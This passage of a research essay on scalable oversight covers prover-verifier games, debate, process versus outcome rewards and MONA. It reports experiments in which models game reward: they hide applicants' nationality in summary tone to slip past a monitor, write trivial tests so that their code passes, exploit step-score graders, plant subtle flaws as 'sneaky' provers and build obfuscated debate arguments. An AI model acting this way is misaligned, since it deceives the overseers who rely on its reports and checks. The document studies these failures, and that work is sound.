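The game of Anil and colleagues would be useless to Ann, because the verifier can't ask anything. Hammond and Adam-Day show that with a single message from the prover and no tolerance for false acceptances, a protocol can settle only problems in NP, whose "yes" answers have a certificate that is quick to check, such as a completed sudoku. If the verifier may toss coins and sometimes be wrong, the protocol could in principle do more, but then the game's equilibria no longer match the valid proofs. The losses are averages over problems, so a verifier may do best by getting a common problem right and letting the prover fool it on rare ones.

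Their alternative lets the two sides exchange many messages and replaces the averages with worst cases. Let *W*yes be the verifier's highest probability of error on any problem whose answer is yes, and *W*no the same for problems whose answer is no:

verifier's loss = *W*yes + *W*no

prover's loss = *W*yes − *W*no

With these losses, if a problem has a valid proof system, a pair of strategies is a valid interactive proof exactly when it is an approximate verifier-leading equilibrium. Interaction expands the class of problems that a verifier can settle from NP to PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. With two provers that cannot communicate, the verifier can settle still more problems, because it can check their answers against each other.

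| Protocol | Provers | Exchange | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anil and colleagues | one | one message | NP |
| Debate | two, opposed | many messages | PSPACE |
| Hammond and Adam-Day | one | many messages | PSPACE |
| Hammond and Adam-Day | two, questioned separately | many messages | NEXP (certificates may be exponentially long) |

These classes describe provers with unlimited computing power, which no trained network has. In a small experiment, Hammond and Adam-Day had networks decide whether two graphs of about ten points were the same apart from their labels. A verifier that could ask questions learned to do this almost perfectly, and interaction helped most when the verifier was too small to solve the task alone. In a harder experiment, a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, used help from the larger GPT-4o to check programs, some of which contained a planted bug, typically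 a change of about seven characters. The best protocols improved accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone. Hammond and Adam-Day caution that the theory's guarantees do not fully carry over to trained networks.

### Right answers by any route

All these guarantees concern whether an answer is right, and none depends on how the prover found it. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that legibility in their sense ignores how the prover reasoned. They define a correct solution by its final answer alone, so soundness excludes convincing cases for wrong answers but allows an invented derivation of a right one. Policy F from the earlier example, which recognises the disease and invents its reasons, would still fail the test, but only because it argues convincingly for the wrong diagnosis 10% of the time.

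A prover can therefore use any skill it has, even one that nobody could put into words, as long as the verifier can check the result. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, call this "verifiability without transparency". One of their examples is Freivalds' check of a matrix product. To test whether *AB* = *C*, the verifier picks a random column *r* of zeros and ones, computes *A*(*Br*) and compares it with *Cr*. If *C* is wrong, the two differ with probability at least 1/2. For 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, each round takes about three million multiplications, while computing the product by the ordinary method takes a billion. The check does not depend on how the prover arrived at *C*.

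Zhang and colleagues also allow for a human verifier who makes mistakes. Five rounds of Freivalds' check reduce the chance of accepting a wrong matrix product to about 3%. If the person makes a mistake in one round in 50, a correct product passes all five rounds about 90% of the time. Twenty rounds would reduce the chance of false acceptance to about one in a million, but a correct product would then pass only about two times in three. More rounds catch more false claims but also reject more true ones, so people need checks that are easy to carry out.

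Kim and Lee use this freedom to split the work between a solver and a translator. They object that completeness, as Kirchner and colleagues define it, requires the prover to be right about every problem, though a model could easily be wrong about some and still write checkable solutions to the rest. In their game, the solver is trained only to be right, and the translator then rewrites its solutions for the verifier. They prove that in equilibrium the translator keeps the solver's answers and the verifier accepts all the right ones and none of the wrong ones. They call the translator "faithful", meaning only that its final answer matches the solver's.

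Some proofs, called zero-knowledge proofs, reveal only that the claim is true. Ann learns that the balls differ in colour, but not which of them is red. Hammond and Adam-Day describe a version of their game that rewards the prover for producing such proofs. That could stop customers from copying a company's model by questioning it. But an overseer who hoped to learn the prover's skill would learn only the answer from such a proof.

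EchoNext's verdicts don't come with a certificate. A cardiologist could imitate Ann by shuffling ECGs from patients whose ultrasound results are already known and having the network sort them. That would show that the network has a skill, but the cardiologist would still need an ultrasound to check whether its verdict on the next patient is right.

### Two results from mathematics

Certificates work best in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that the release consisted of a four-page note and 17 million lines of source code for Lean, a program that checks proofs step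 by step, with no paper. Someone who read a line every ten seconds for eight hours a day would need 16 years to finish the code.

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof a day later. People had to read very little of it, and they didn't have to trust Alpöge or Claude. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Two tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

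On 25 November a group at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of 300,000. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the shorter version passed every check too. Explaining the proof to people is taking longer. Rubinstein's guide, a 265-page draft, reduces the Riemann hypothesis to 13 other statements and proves none of them outright.

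The Lean code spells out every step, so the proof itself is not tacit for Lean, though it is far too long for a person to follow. The code doesn't record why Claude tried those steps. An overseer who rewarded only arguments a mathematician could follow would have given the 17 million lines no reward, while one who rewarded whatever the checkers accept would have given them full reward.

Another result from 2026 has a certificate that people can check for themselves. The Jacobian conjecture says that another polynomial map can undo a map built from polynomials if a quantity called the map's Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere. An AI model, Fable, helped find a counterexample in three dimensions. To check it, a reader can compute the determinant and confirm that two different points land in the same place, which means that nothing could undo the map. In *A digestion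 of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it. The skill used to find it could stay entirely tacit without weakening the result.

### Obfuscated arguments

Most of what an expert knows cannot be checked with a simple calculation such as multiplication. Debate is meant for such cases. Two models break the disputed question into smaller ones until the human judge can settle one of them. With unlimited computing power, an honest debater could always find the flaw in a false argument. Barnes and Christiano tried the method with human debaters in *Debate update* and found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument whose flaw neither side could locate.

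Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater who wants to show that it is prime picks a number *X* and claims that there is no prime factor below *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these two claims is false, but would have to be able to factor RSA-2048 to say reliably which. The dishonest debater can raise a similar objection to the honest debater's proof that the quick test works, saying that one of its steps must be wrong but that it is hard to tell which.

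Barnes and Christiano admit that a judge could learn to distrust this trick, because factoring is known to be hard. They had more trouble with physics problems, where they could construct such arguments for every question they studied. To construct one, the debater chooses a subclaim that would support the false answer and has about an even chance of being true, argues for it, and repeats. After many rounds, the debater has either arrived at a true claim or collected enough false ones to defend almost anything.

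Honest arguments can look the same. Barnes and Christiano observe that experts can justifiably be 90% confident of an answer far more often than they can write an argument for it that a layperson could check. Experts' concepts shorten their reasoning, and they may trust those concepts because of experience that they can't spell out in steps. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* makes the related point about computation that an argument that is short in a form an AI can judge may be impossibly long in a form a human can judge.

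A judge who trusts long arguments will therefore reward obfuscation, but one who distrusts them will reject some honest experts and so unintentionally select against tacit competence.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. A prover splits a claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives each a probability of being true. The prover then chooses a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The prover splits that subclaim in turn, and the process repeats until a human judges the last one. The prover earns reward for predicting the direction of the estimator's errors, in proportion to their size.

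Suppose the prover claims that a number is prime because it has no factor in any of ten ranges. The estimator knows that the number has a factor but not which range contains it, so it gives each range a 10% chance. The prover doesn't know which range it is either, so it can't pick out one where the estimate is badly wrong, and the estimator wins without locating the flaw.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a form of soundness for this protocol. For any prover, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward close to what it has earned by giving correct answers, and this estimator needs only moderately more computing power than the prover. But the computation required includes a factor of 2^(3*q), where *q* is the number of subclaims per round. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so each round must have few subclaims.

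Completeness needs two further assumptions. The first is stability. A decomposition is *ρ*-stable if changing each subclaim's answer with probability at most *ε* changes the conclusion with probability at most *ρε*. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support, say 40 out of 60. Ten of the 40 would have to be wrong to destroy the majority, so each could be wrong with probability 1/4 before the conclusion was sure to fail, and *ρ* is 4. A chain of 40 steps that must all be true has a *ρ* of 40, because a 1/40 chance of error in each step could make the conclusion certain to be false.

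An honest prover earns an average reward of at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of times the claim is split. With *d* = 3, that is 1/256 for the drug and about one in 2.6 million for a decomposition with *ρ* = 40. The estimator must be accurate enough to detect such a small reward, which soon takes more work than writing out the whole argument. The protocol therefore works well for conclusions that rest on many independent pieces of evidence, but badly for delicate chains of reasoning. An earlier version of the paper defined stability through conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. The corrected version, dated July 2026, uses the overall probability that each subclaim changes.

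The second assumption, that the prover can answer every subclaim that comes up, matters more for tacit competence. If both assumptions hold for nearly all questions, then in equilibrium the prover answers nearly all of them correctly. But EchoNext's successor might recognise a diseased heart and still be unable to determine whether any particular feature of the trace supports the diagnosis. The estimator could then give the successor's subclaims probabilities that are too low, and the successor would have no reliable way to show this, so it would lose the debate even though its diagnosis was right. Its developers would at least see its average reward fall below the level that the theorem guarantees to a prover that can defend its answers.

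## Experiments that reward steps instead of answers

Having a grader score every step of a written solution is simpler than debate. Ought's example of the opposite approach is MuZero, which learned expert play at Go, chess and shogi without human games or built-in rules. One of its three neural networks predicts the effect of each move, but in numbers that need not make sense to a player.

MuZero therefore acquired a tacit skill from results alone. Ought admitted that training a whole system on results almost always improves any single measure of performance. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained this way had already beaten systems built from understandable parts. A commenter doubted that developers who wanted better results would keep the parts understandable. If training on results has the same advantage for written reasoning, a model rewarded for its steps should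 get fewer answers right than one rewarded for its answers, but early experiments in mathematics found no such loss.

### How a process reward model works

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, built a process reward model at OpenAI. They had a language model write solutions to hard mathematics problems, one step per line. People then labelled the steps positive, neutral or negative, usually stopping at the first negative one. This produced about 800,000 labels for 75,000 solutions. The researchers trained another language model, the process reward model, to predict the label at the end of each line.

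This process reward model estimates the probability that each step of a new solution is correct, then multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. A solution with ten steps at 0.95 each scores about 0.60. If one of the ten drops to 0.1, the score falls to about 0.06. Multiplying also puts long solutions at a slight disadvantage, since twenty steps at 0.95 score about 0.36. Developers can use the scores to pick the best of many finished solutions or as rewards in training.

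The labelling instructions told people to accept a step only if it was appropriate, reasonable and correct, and contained only computations that were easy to verify. Every other step was labelled negative. A correct leap that a reader couldn't easily verify therefore got the same label as a mistake, and a model trained to predict the labels would learn to give such leaps low scores.

### Right answers and sound reasoning

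*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, by Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), was the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback. They trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter language model on grade-school word problems. Some versions learned only from whether their final answers were right. Others learned to imitate solutions written by people, which counts as process supervision because every written step is a target.

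The researchers counted wrong final answers and had people check solutions with right final answers for incorrect steps. They counted reasoning errors only in solutions with right answers because a program can easily filter out wrong answers, but not bad reasoning that ends in a right one. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. A model trained on final answers correctly answered that he uses 12 masks in two days, but its solution stated that "there are 2 days in a day".

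For each problem, the systems generated 96 solutions and chose one, either by majority vote or with a reward model. An outcome reward model predicts only whether the final answer is right.

| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong final answers | Reasoning errors among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
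| Final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then outcome-model scores | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then process-model scores | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Supervising the steps made little difference to the final answers but substantially reduced reasoning errors. The reasoning-error figures are noisy. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if both raters had to agree that a solution contained an error, and 31.7% if one rater was enough.

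The last row is the most relevant to tacit competence, because the researchers trained the model on step scores in that experiment. At each point in a solution, the model wrote 96 candidates for the next step, and the process reward model picked one. The researchers then trained the model to imitate the finished solutions, and repeated the cycle. When the resulting model wrote one solution per problem, it got 34.4% of the answers wrong, compared with 41.1% after imitation alone and 35.0% after imitation followed by training on final answers. If the step scores had suppressed a valuable skill, the model should have done worse than the one trained on final answers.

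But grade-school arithmetic leaves little room for tacit skill, because anyone who can solve these problems can write down how in a few lines. The model had also learned to imitate human solutions before it was trained with the step scores, so it might already have lost other methods. And the process reward model began as a copy of the outcome reward model, so its scores may have contained some information about final answers.

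The outcome reward model had learned only from final answers, yet its predictions agreed with people's step labels more often (85%) than with its own training labels (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier to learn than working out the answer. In mathematics, then, a model trained on such a model's scores may in effect be rewarded for its steps. The researchers warn that this might not hold in other fields, where bad steps can lead to highly rated results. For instance, manipulating users may raise their reported satisfaction.

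### Choosing a solution or changing the model

Lightman and colleagues used a stronger model, harder problems and far more step labels. Their system wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and the solution that the process reward model scored highest had the right final answer 78.2% of the time. The solution that an outcome reward model scored highest was right less often, and only slightly more often than a majority vote. On 234 questions from recent examinations in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, the process reward model's choice among 100 solutions was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for the majority vote.

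The two reward models had different training data, so the researchers also ran a fairer comparison with smaller models. They used their large process reward model to label solutions in place of humans. Each small reward model then trained on the same solutions with different labels. Step labels worked best at every amount of data they tested. The researchers think Uesato and colleagues saw little difference in final answers because they had too few step labels.

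Labels based on checking the final answer worked worst. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to solutions that reached the right answer by incorrect reasoning and so got an undeserved positive label. That description is fair if the goal is to train a grader of written proofs, but such a solution may also come from a model that knew the answer and couldn't explain it, in which case the positive label rewards a real skill.

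Lightman and colleagues concluded that process supervision has a negative "alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performs better. This conclusion applies to choosing among finished solutions. They deliberately never trained the model that wrote the solutions on the step scores, so their experiment could not have removed any of its skills. In *ToolComp*, Nath, Raja and colleagues (2025) found a similar result for tasks that require several tools, such as web search and a calculator. Process reward models ranked attempts better than outcome reward models did, by 19% for an untuned model's attempts and by 11% for a tuned model's. This experiment also tested only how well the reward models chose among attempts.

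Suppose that 5% of a model's correct solutions contain a leap nobody can follow, and that a process reward model picks these solutions half as often as other correct ones. If developers use the reward model only to choose which solutions to show, users see fewer leaps, but the model still writes them in 5% of its correct solutions. If developers instead retrain the model on the chosen solutions, the ratio of solutions with leaps to those without halves each round. After five rounds, only about one correct solution in 600 contains a leap.

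Selecting among a model's solutions can even bring out a rare skill, if the written reasoning shows it. One trigonometry problem required several identities in an order that was far from obvious, and the model solved it in about one attempt in 1,000. The process reward model picked a correct solution from 1,860 attempts. A majority vote would almost certainly have missed it.

### When results are enough

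Step labels are expensive, and *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that under certain conditions they provide little that results do not. For example, if a solution with steps A and B earns 0.5 in total, one with A and C earns 0.4, and one with B and C earns 0.3, then A must be worth 0.3, B 0.2 and C 0.1, even though nobody scored the steps separately. With noisier and more varied data, an algorithm can look for the step rewards that best fit the totals.

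Their main theorem limits how wrong these inferred rewards can be about the average total reward of a new policy:

error ≤ constant × *H*^(3/2) × √(*C* × log(|*R*|/*δ*) / *n*)

Here *H* is the number of steps, *n* the number of scored solutions, |*R*| the number of reward functions the algorithm considers, and *δ* the probability that the bound fails. The coverage coefficient *C* is the largest factor by which the new policy takes any step more often than the policy that produced the data. Doubling the number of steps requires eight times as many scored solutions to keep the error constant. This increase is substantial, but it is much slower than the increase in the number of possible solutions, which grows exponentially with the number of steps.

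The theorem assumes that the total reward is the sum of the step rewards and that the true reward function is among those the algorithm considers. It also requires the data to cover whatever the new policy will do. If the new policy makes a leap that never occurs in the data, *C* is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing.

The assumption about totals matters most here because the theorem compares two ways of reporting the same reward, as a total or step by step. An overseer who wants each step to be legible is adding a requirement that a check of the final answer doesn't measure, so no amount of data on final answers would show whether it is met. The theorem shows that an overseer may not need step labels to get correct answers, but it leaves open whether the overseer needs them to get legible reasoning.

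Jia and colleagues also showed how to compute step rewards without asking a person to judge the steps. The reward for a step can be its advantage, which is how much it raises the expected final reward. Suppose a model would solve a problem 30% of the time from some point, and 80% of the time after one more step. The reward for that step is 0.5, whether or not a reader understands it. So step rewards need not select against tacit competence unless the step labels depend on what a reader can follow.

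### DeepSeek-R1 and the return to answers

The Chinese company DeepSeek made the best-known argument for leaving human reasoning out of the reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that earned reward only for correct answers and for separating its reasoning from its answer. During training, its score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

DeepSeek gave two reasons for this design. The practical reason was that models learn to exploit neural reward models during long reinforcement learning runs, whether these score outcomes or steps, and retraining the reward models to keep up takes a lot of resources. The other was a hypothesis that reasoning patterns defined by people might limit what the model explores. Human-written solutions often leave out reflection and checking, so a model that imitates them may not learn to do either.

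Although R1-Zero was rewarded only for its answers, its solutions became longer during training, and it increasingly wrote out checks and alternative approaches that people tend to leave unstated. Its writing was also hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

For R1-Zero's successor, R1, DeepSeek started again from the same base model and first trained it on a few thousand examples of more conversational, human-looking reasoning. An early version scored 59.0% on AIME and 58.0% on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, where R1-Zero scored 77.9% and 88.1%. DeepSeek attributed the lower scores to the small number of examples, and this version had not yet had R1's reinforcement learning for reasoning, so the gap may not come from imitating people. The finished R1 reached 79.8% on AIME but only 78.8% on the olympiad. So many things changed between the two models, including a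 reward for keeping to one language, that we can't tell from these scores how much human-looking reasoning hurt performance. DeepSeek's hypothesis about exploration may be right, but testing it would require two otherwise identical training runs.

### How models exploit step scores

DeepSeek tried process reward models early in the project. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a study of how research projects develop, the company dropped them because it is hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. DeepSeek also wrote that a reward model for steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking", in which a model earns a high reward in ways its developers don't want.

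*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports similar trouble. The researchers split the reasoning by sentence, line or explicit tag, and scored the pieces using another language model, fixed rules and measures of the model's uncertainty. None of these methods helped at any of the three model sizes on either of the two datasets. A step reward that seemed plausible for linear algebra helped little with logic.

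In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) combined step scores into one reward for the whole solution and trained a small language model on it. The scores rose while the share of correct answers stayed flat. The language model had learned to exploit the process reward model by writing text that scored highly. This resembles the case in the worked example where only the text earns reward.

Agrawal and colleagues also compared the step scores of correct and incorrect solutions. On a standard set of problems, the scores matched correctness fairly well. On harder sets, many correct solutions scored low, so training on the scores would have made some correct solutions rarer. They did not examine whether these solutions were unconventional, badly explained or too hard for the process reward model to judge.

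Their remedy uses step scores only when every attempt at a problem is wrong, because the answers then give the model nothing to learn from. This happens often on hard problems. A model that solves a problem once in 20 attempts will fail all of a group of eight about two-thirds of the time. If some attempts are right and others wrong, the model learns only from the answers. When the algorithm does use step scores, it credits each step with its own score plus the scores of the steps that follow, and compares this total with the average for that problem. A trick that raises all these totals equally is therefore not rewarded, but one that raises some totals more than others still could be.

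With this method, average accuracy on six problem sets rose by about 20% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter model. The method is unlikely to penalize a correct solution for an unexplained leap, because the algorithm ignores the step scores if any attempt at the problem is correct.

### Rewarding an overseer's approval

Even when each step has its own score, results can still affect the steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action according to all the reward that follows it, so an early step that makes a later one pay better becomes more common, whatever the overseer thought of it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a method from Google DeepMind, cut this connection. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The two methods reward action *i* as follows:

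ordinary: reward for action *i* + expected rewards for all later actions

MONA: reward for action *i* + overseer's approval of action *i*

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer may consult experts or spend days on the estimate, but must not look at what happened next. A model can still learn long plans this way, as long as each action looks useful to the overseer.

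In one experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned reward for writing valid tests and for passing them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it wrote correct but trivial tests that were easy to pass, and earned a high reward for programs that failed proper tests. With MONA, which prevented this exploitation, the model earned less reward but wrote better programs.

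Another experiment tests something closer to tacit competence. A model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decided each case from its own rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow agreed with that decision only 70% of the time.

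Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model soon scored higher than was possible without using the applicant's nationality, yet the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The model had encoded the nationality in the tone of its summaries. For one Welsh applicant, whose loan it was supposed to accept, the summary mentioned income and expenses without concern. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the summary warned of very little disposable income. Swapping nationalities throughout the data sharply reduced the model's score, which confirmed that its decisions depended on them.

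With MONA, the score was close to the best possible without using nationality, and swapping nationalities made no difference. The only performance lost was the accuracy that the hidden information would have provided. The overseer wanted that loss in this case, but the method would also discard a hidden pattern that was valuable.

In one run, the researchers mistakenly rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information in its summaries. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to use information it does not state, but it does not show that the monitor's penalty taught the model to hide that information.

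In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol, the 37th of their second game, that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that such a move would be "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with MONA, because no overseer would have approved of it in advance. They did not test this, but it follows from the method. The same would apply if a successor to EchoNext, trained with MONA, referred a patient for an ultrasound when the ECG looked normal to every cardiologist. Even if the ultrasound later revealed a faulty valve, the model would not be rewarded for that result.

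The loss depends on how much the overseer can foresee. Farquhar and colleagues proved that if approval equals the long-term value an expert would get after each action, MONA does at least as well as the expert. With perfect foresight, it finds the best policy. An overseer could also approve actions because the model's earlier ones had turned out well, without understanding any of them. That would preserve some tacit skill, but it would also make the reward depend on results again. When the researchers based approval on the decisions of a second, fixed model that read the summaries, the trained model learned to influence those decisions through the tone of its summaries, and nationality mattered again.

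MONA's designers do not recommend it for current systems, because they think developers can still detect and correct those systems' failures. They intend it for systems whose strategies people can no longer evaluate. A strategy that nobody understands may be brilliant or harmful, and the overseer gives up the brilliant ones to avoid the harmful ones.

### Step rewards in 2026

Developers still use step rewards. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's results, says that rewards for verifiable answers capture intermediate reasoning poorly, and presents step-level scoring as one possible improvement. In 2026, Agrawal and colleagues described answer-based rewards as a core driver of progress in reasoning models, and they added step scores only where answers gave no signal. On tasks without a checkable answer, an overseer may have little to reward besides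 the steps.

None of these experiments measured how many correct but unconventional solutions a model loses when it is trained on step scores, and there may be no such study yet. Final-answer accuracy cannot reveal this loss, because a model may lose unusual solutions to some problems while getting better at ordinary solutions to others. The public labels from Lightman and colleagues cannot reveal it either, since a negative label can mean that a step was wrong or only that it was hard to verify.

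A direct test would start with problems that a model solves only by steps its readers reject. Researchers could train one copy of the model using scores for its steps and another using scores for its answers, then count how many of those problems each copy still solves. They would also have to ask the copy trained on step scores for answers without steps, to check whether it had lost the skill or only stopped using it.

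## Experiments that train models to write checkable solutions

In most experiments on process supervision, people decide which steps are acceptable. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI left that decision to a small language model, the verifier in their prover-verifier game. The verifier's score for each written solution goes into the prover's reward, so the prover should get a lower reward when it uses a skill the verifier can't follow.

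### The training loop

The prover and the verifier both came from the GPT-4 family, but the prover's initial training used about a thousand times as much computing power. The researchers then trained both models a little further on mathematical text, including derivations written by people. For problems, they used a standard set of grade-school word problems and another 100,000 generated by ChatGPT. They trained the verifier on half of these and the prover on the other half.

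Each round begins by training the verifier, which compares two solutions to the same problem and learns to give the correct one a higher score. The difference between the scores is the log odds that the first solution is the correct one, so scores of 3 and 1 amount to 88% confidence in the first. A solution counts as correct whenever its final answer is right, and the labels don't show which step went wrong or which solution is clearer.

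The prover trains next. Half the time its prompt asks for a helpful solution. The rest of the time the prompt asks it to be sneaky and slip in a subtle flaw that changes the answer, supposedly as a study aid. The prover writes several solutions to each problem, and the algorithm subtracts their average score from each one's score to get *V*′. In the helpful role, the reward is:

- *V*′ if *V*′ is above 0 and the answer is right
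- −*V*′ if *V*′ is above 0 and the answer is wrong
- −1 if *V*′ is 0 or below, whatever the answer

In the sneaky role, "right" and "wrong" change places. Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions with an average score of 1:

| Verifier's score | *V*′ | Final answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | right | 2 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | wrong | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | right | −1 |
| −1 | −2 | wrong | −1 |

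Under this reward, a right answer with an unconvincing derivation scores lower than a wrong answer with a mildly convincing one, so the reward selects quite directly against unexplained skill. It also violates an assumption of the theorem behind the game, which requires any solution that fits the prover's role to score higher than any that doesn't. Kirchner and colleagues used this reward because training went better with it.

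The researchers also tried a reward that penalises unexplained skill less. It gives a helpful prover the verifier's score for any right answer and −2 for any wrong one, so a right answer with a poor derivation still scores higher than every wrong answer. But the helpful and sneaky solutions soon differed so much in style that a very small model could tell them apart. The researchers suspect that the verifier then learned to recognise the style instead of the errors. They did not test whether people could follow the solutions from this version.

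After each round, both models go back to their original state, and only the solutions carry over. The next verifier trains on a mixture that includes the latest wrong solutions, so a trick that worked in one round should be less convincing in the next.

### Training for right answers only

For comparison, the researchers trained a prover only to get answers right. Its accuracy rose to about 80%. It also began to solve each problem in several ways, and late in training its solutions were largely unintelligible, even when the answers were correct.

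Seventy-five contractors judged solutions from the various provers and had 45 seconds for each. Half of the solutions were correct. In almost 16,000 judgements, the contractors were slower and less accurate with the answer-trained prover's solutions than with the starting model's, especially on problems that the prover could not solve reliably. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that the contractors made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimized solutions. Length may explain some of this, because a solution that works through the problem three times is hard to read in 45 seconds. A reader who took more time might have done better.

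### What the game achieved

The helpful prover's solutions stayed coherent. Over the rounds it solved more problems, and people judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, people were as good at judging its solutions as the starting model's, although the prover was much better at mathematics than that model. This surprised the researchers, because nobody had rewarded the prover for pleasing human readers. Apparently, solutions that confuse a small model also tend to confuse people who are short of time.

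In one problem, Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, who is three times as old as Aliya, who is 3. The starting model began with Shawna's age, 9. After five rounds, the helpful prover first stated Aliya's age and then worked out the other two one at a time. The sneaky prover's errors also became subtler. In round 1 it gave 5 × 9 as 36. In round 3 its arithmetic was right, but it had multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which made the father 75.

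In a pilot study, people also found the sneaky prover's later errors harder to spot. Kirchner and colleagues warn that this study may be flawed. It had only ten participants, and they saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness could have affected the results.

The game worked about equally well when the verifier had between a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. Training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth. In one case, the prover repeatedly wrote that it would define some useful concepts, then gave a man's age as 385 dollars. A verifier as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that people in the flawed pilot had trouble judging. The researchers suggest that a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier so similar to itself. Another possible reason is that such a verifier can often solve the problem without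 help, so a clear derivation adds little to the score.

An overseer who wants legible reasoning may therefore do better with a weaker verifier. But a weaker verifier also recognises less of what the prover can do and is easier to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained separate sneaky provers to attack the verifiers. After the first round, none of them managed within 8,000 training steps to fool a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power remained vulnerable for several more rounds.

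### The legibility tax

The helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for the prover trained only on answers. OpenAI describes the helpful prover's gain as half of the possible improvement, which implies that the starting model solved about 40%. Kirchner and colleagues call the 20-point gap between the two provers a legibility tax.

They cite Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022) for the term, but the post doesn't contain it. Leike, a co-author of the paper, wrote about a "performance tax", meaning any capability a model loses when developers make it safer or more helpful. The post's other two taxes are the cost of developing the safer model and the delay before its release.

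Leike suggested measuring a performance tax by how much extra computing the model needs to regain its old performance. If the helpful prover had a 60% chance of solving any problem and its attempts were independent, two attempts would include a correct solution 84% of the time. With a perfect verifier to pick out that solution, the tax would be a doubling of the computing used. The real figure would be higher, because a prover that fails a problem once is more likely to fail it again. Leike thought even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market.

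The 20-point gap does not measure lost tacit skill. The provers could work through a problem only in the solution itself, and the answer-trained prover used that space to try each problem several ways. A prover that has to write one tidy derivation loses those extra attempts, even if it can put everything it knows into words. The helpful prover also shared a network with the sneaky one, which may be why its accuracy fell towards the end of each round. Accuracy was still improving from round to round, so longer training might have narrowed the gap.

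To find out whether the helpful prover had lost any skill, Kirchner and colleagues would have had to let it answer without a derivation or with private notes. They acknowledge that they may have overestimated the legibility tax by treating working notes and finished solutions as the same text. They also used only one set of fairly easy problems with quite standardized solutions.

### Rewarding only convincingness

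Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to testing what happens when only stated reasoning counts. The prover was assigned no role, and its reward was the verifier's score, whether or not the answer was correct. This is close to the case in the worked example where all the weight is on the text.

The prover's accuracy eventually collapsed. The researchers ended a round when the prover got fewer than 20% of its training problems right, which is probably well below where it started. They then added right and wrong solutions from every stage of that round to the verifier's training data before starting the next round. Later rounds generally ran longer before accuracy collapsed. Larger verifiers led to higher peak accuracy, and some verifiers became robust enough that the prover's accuracy didn't collapse within 8,000 steps.

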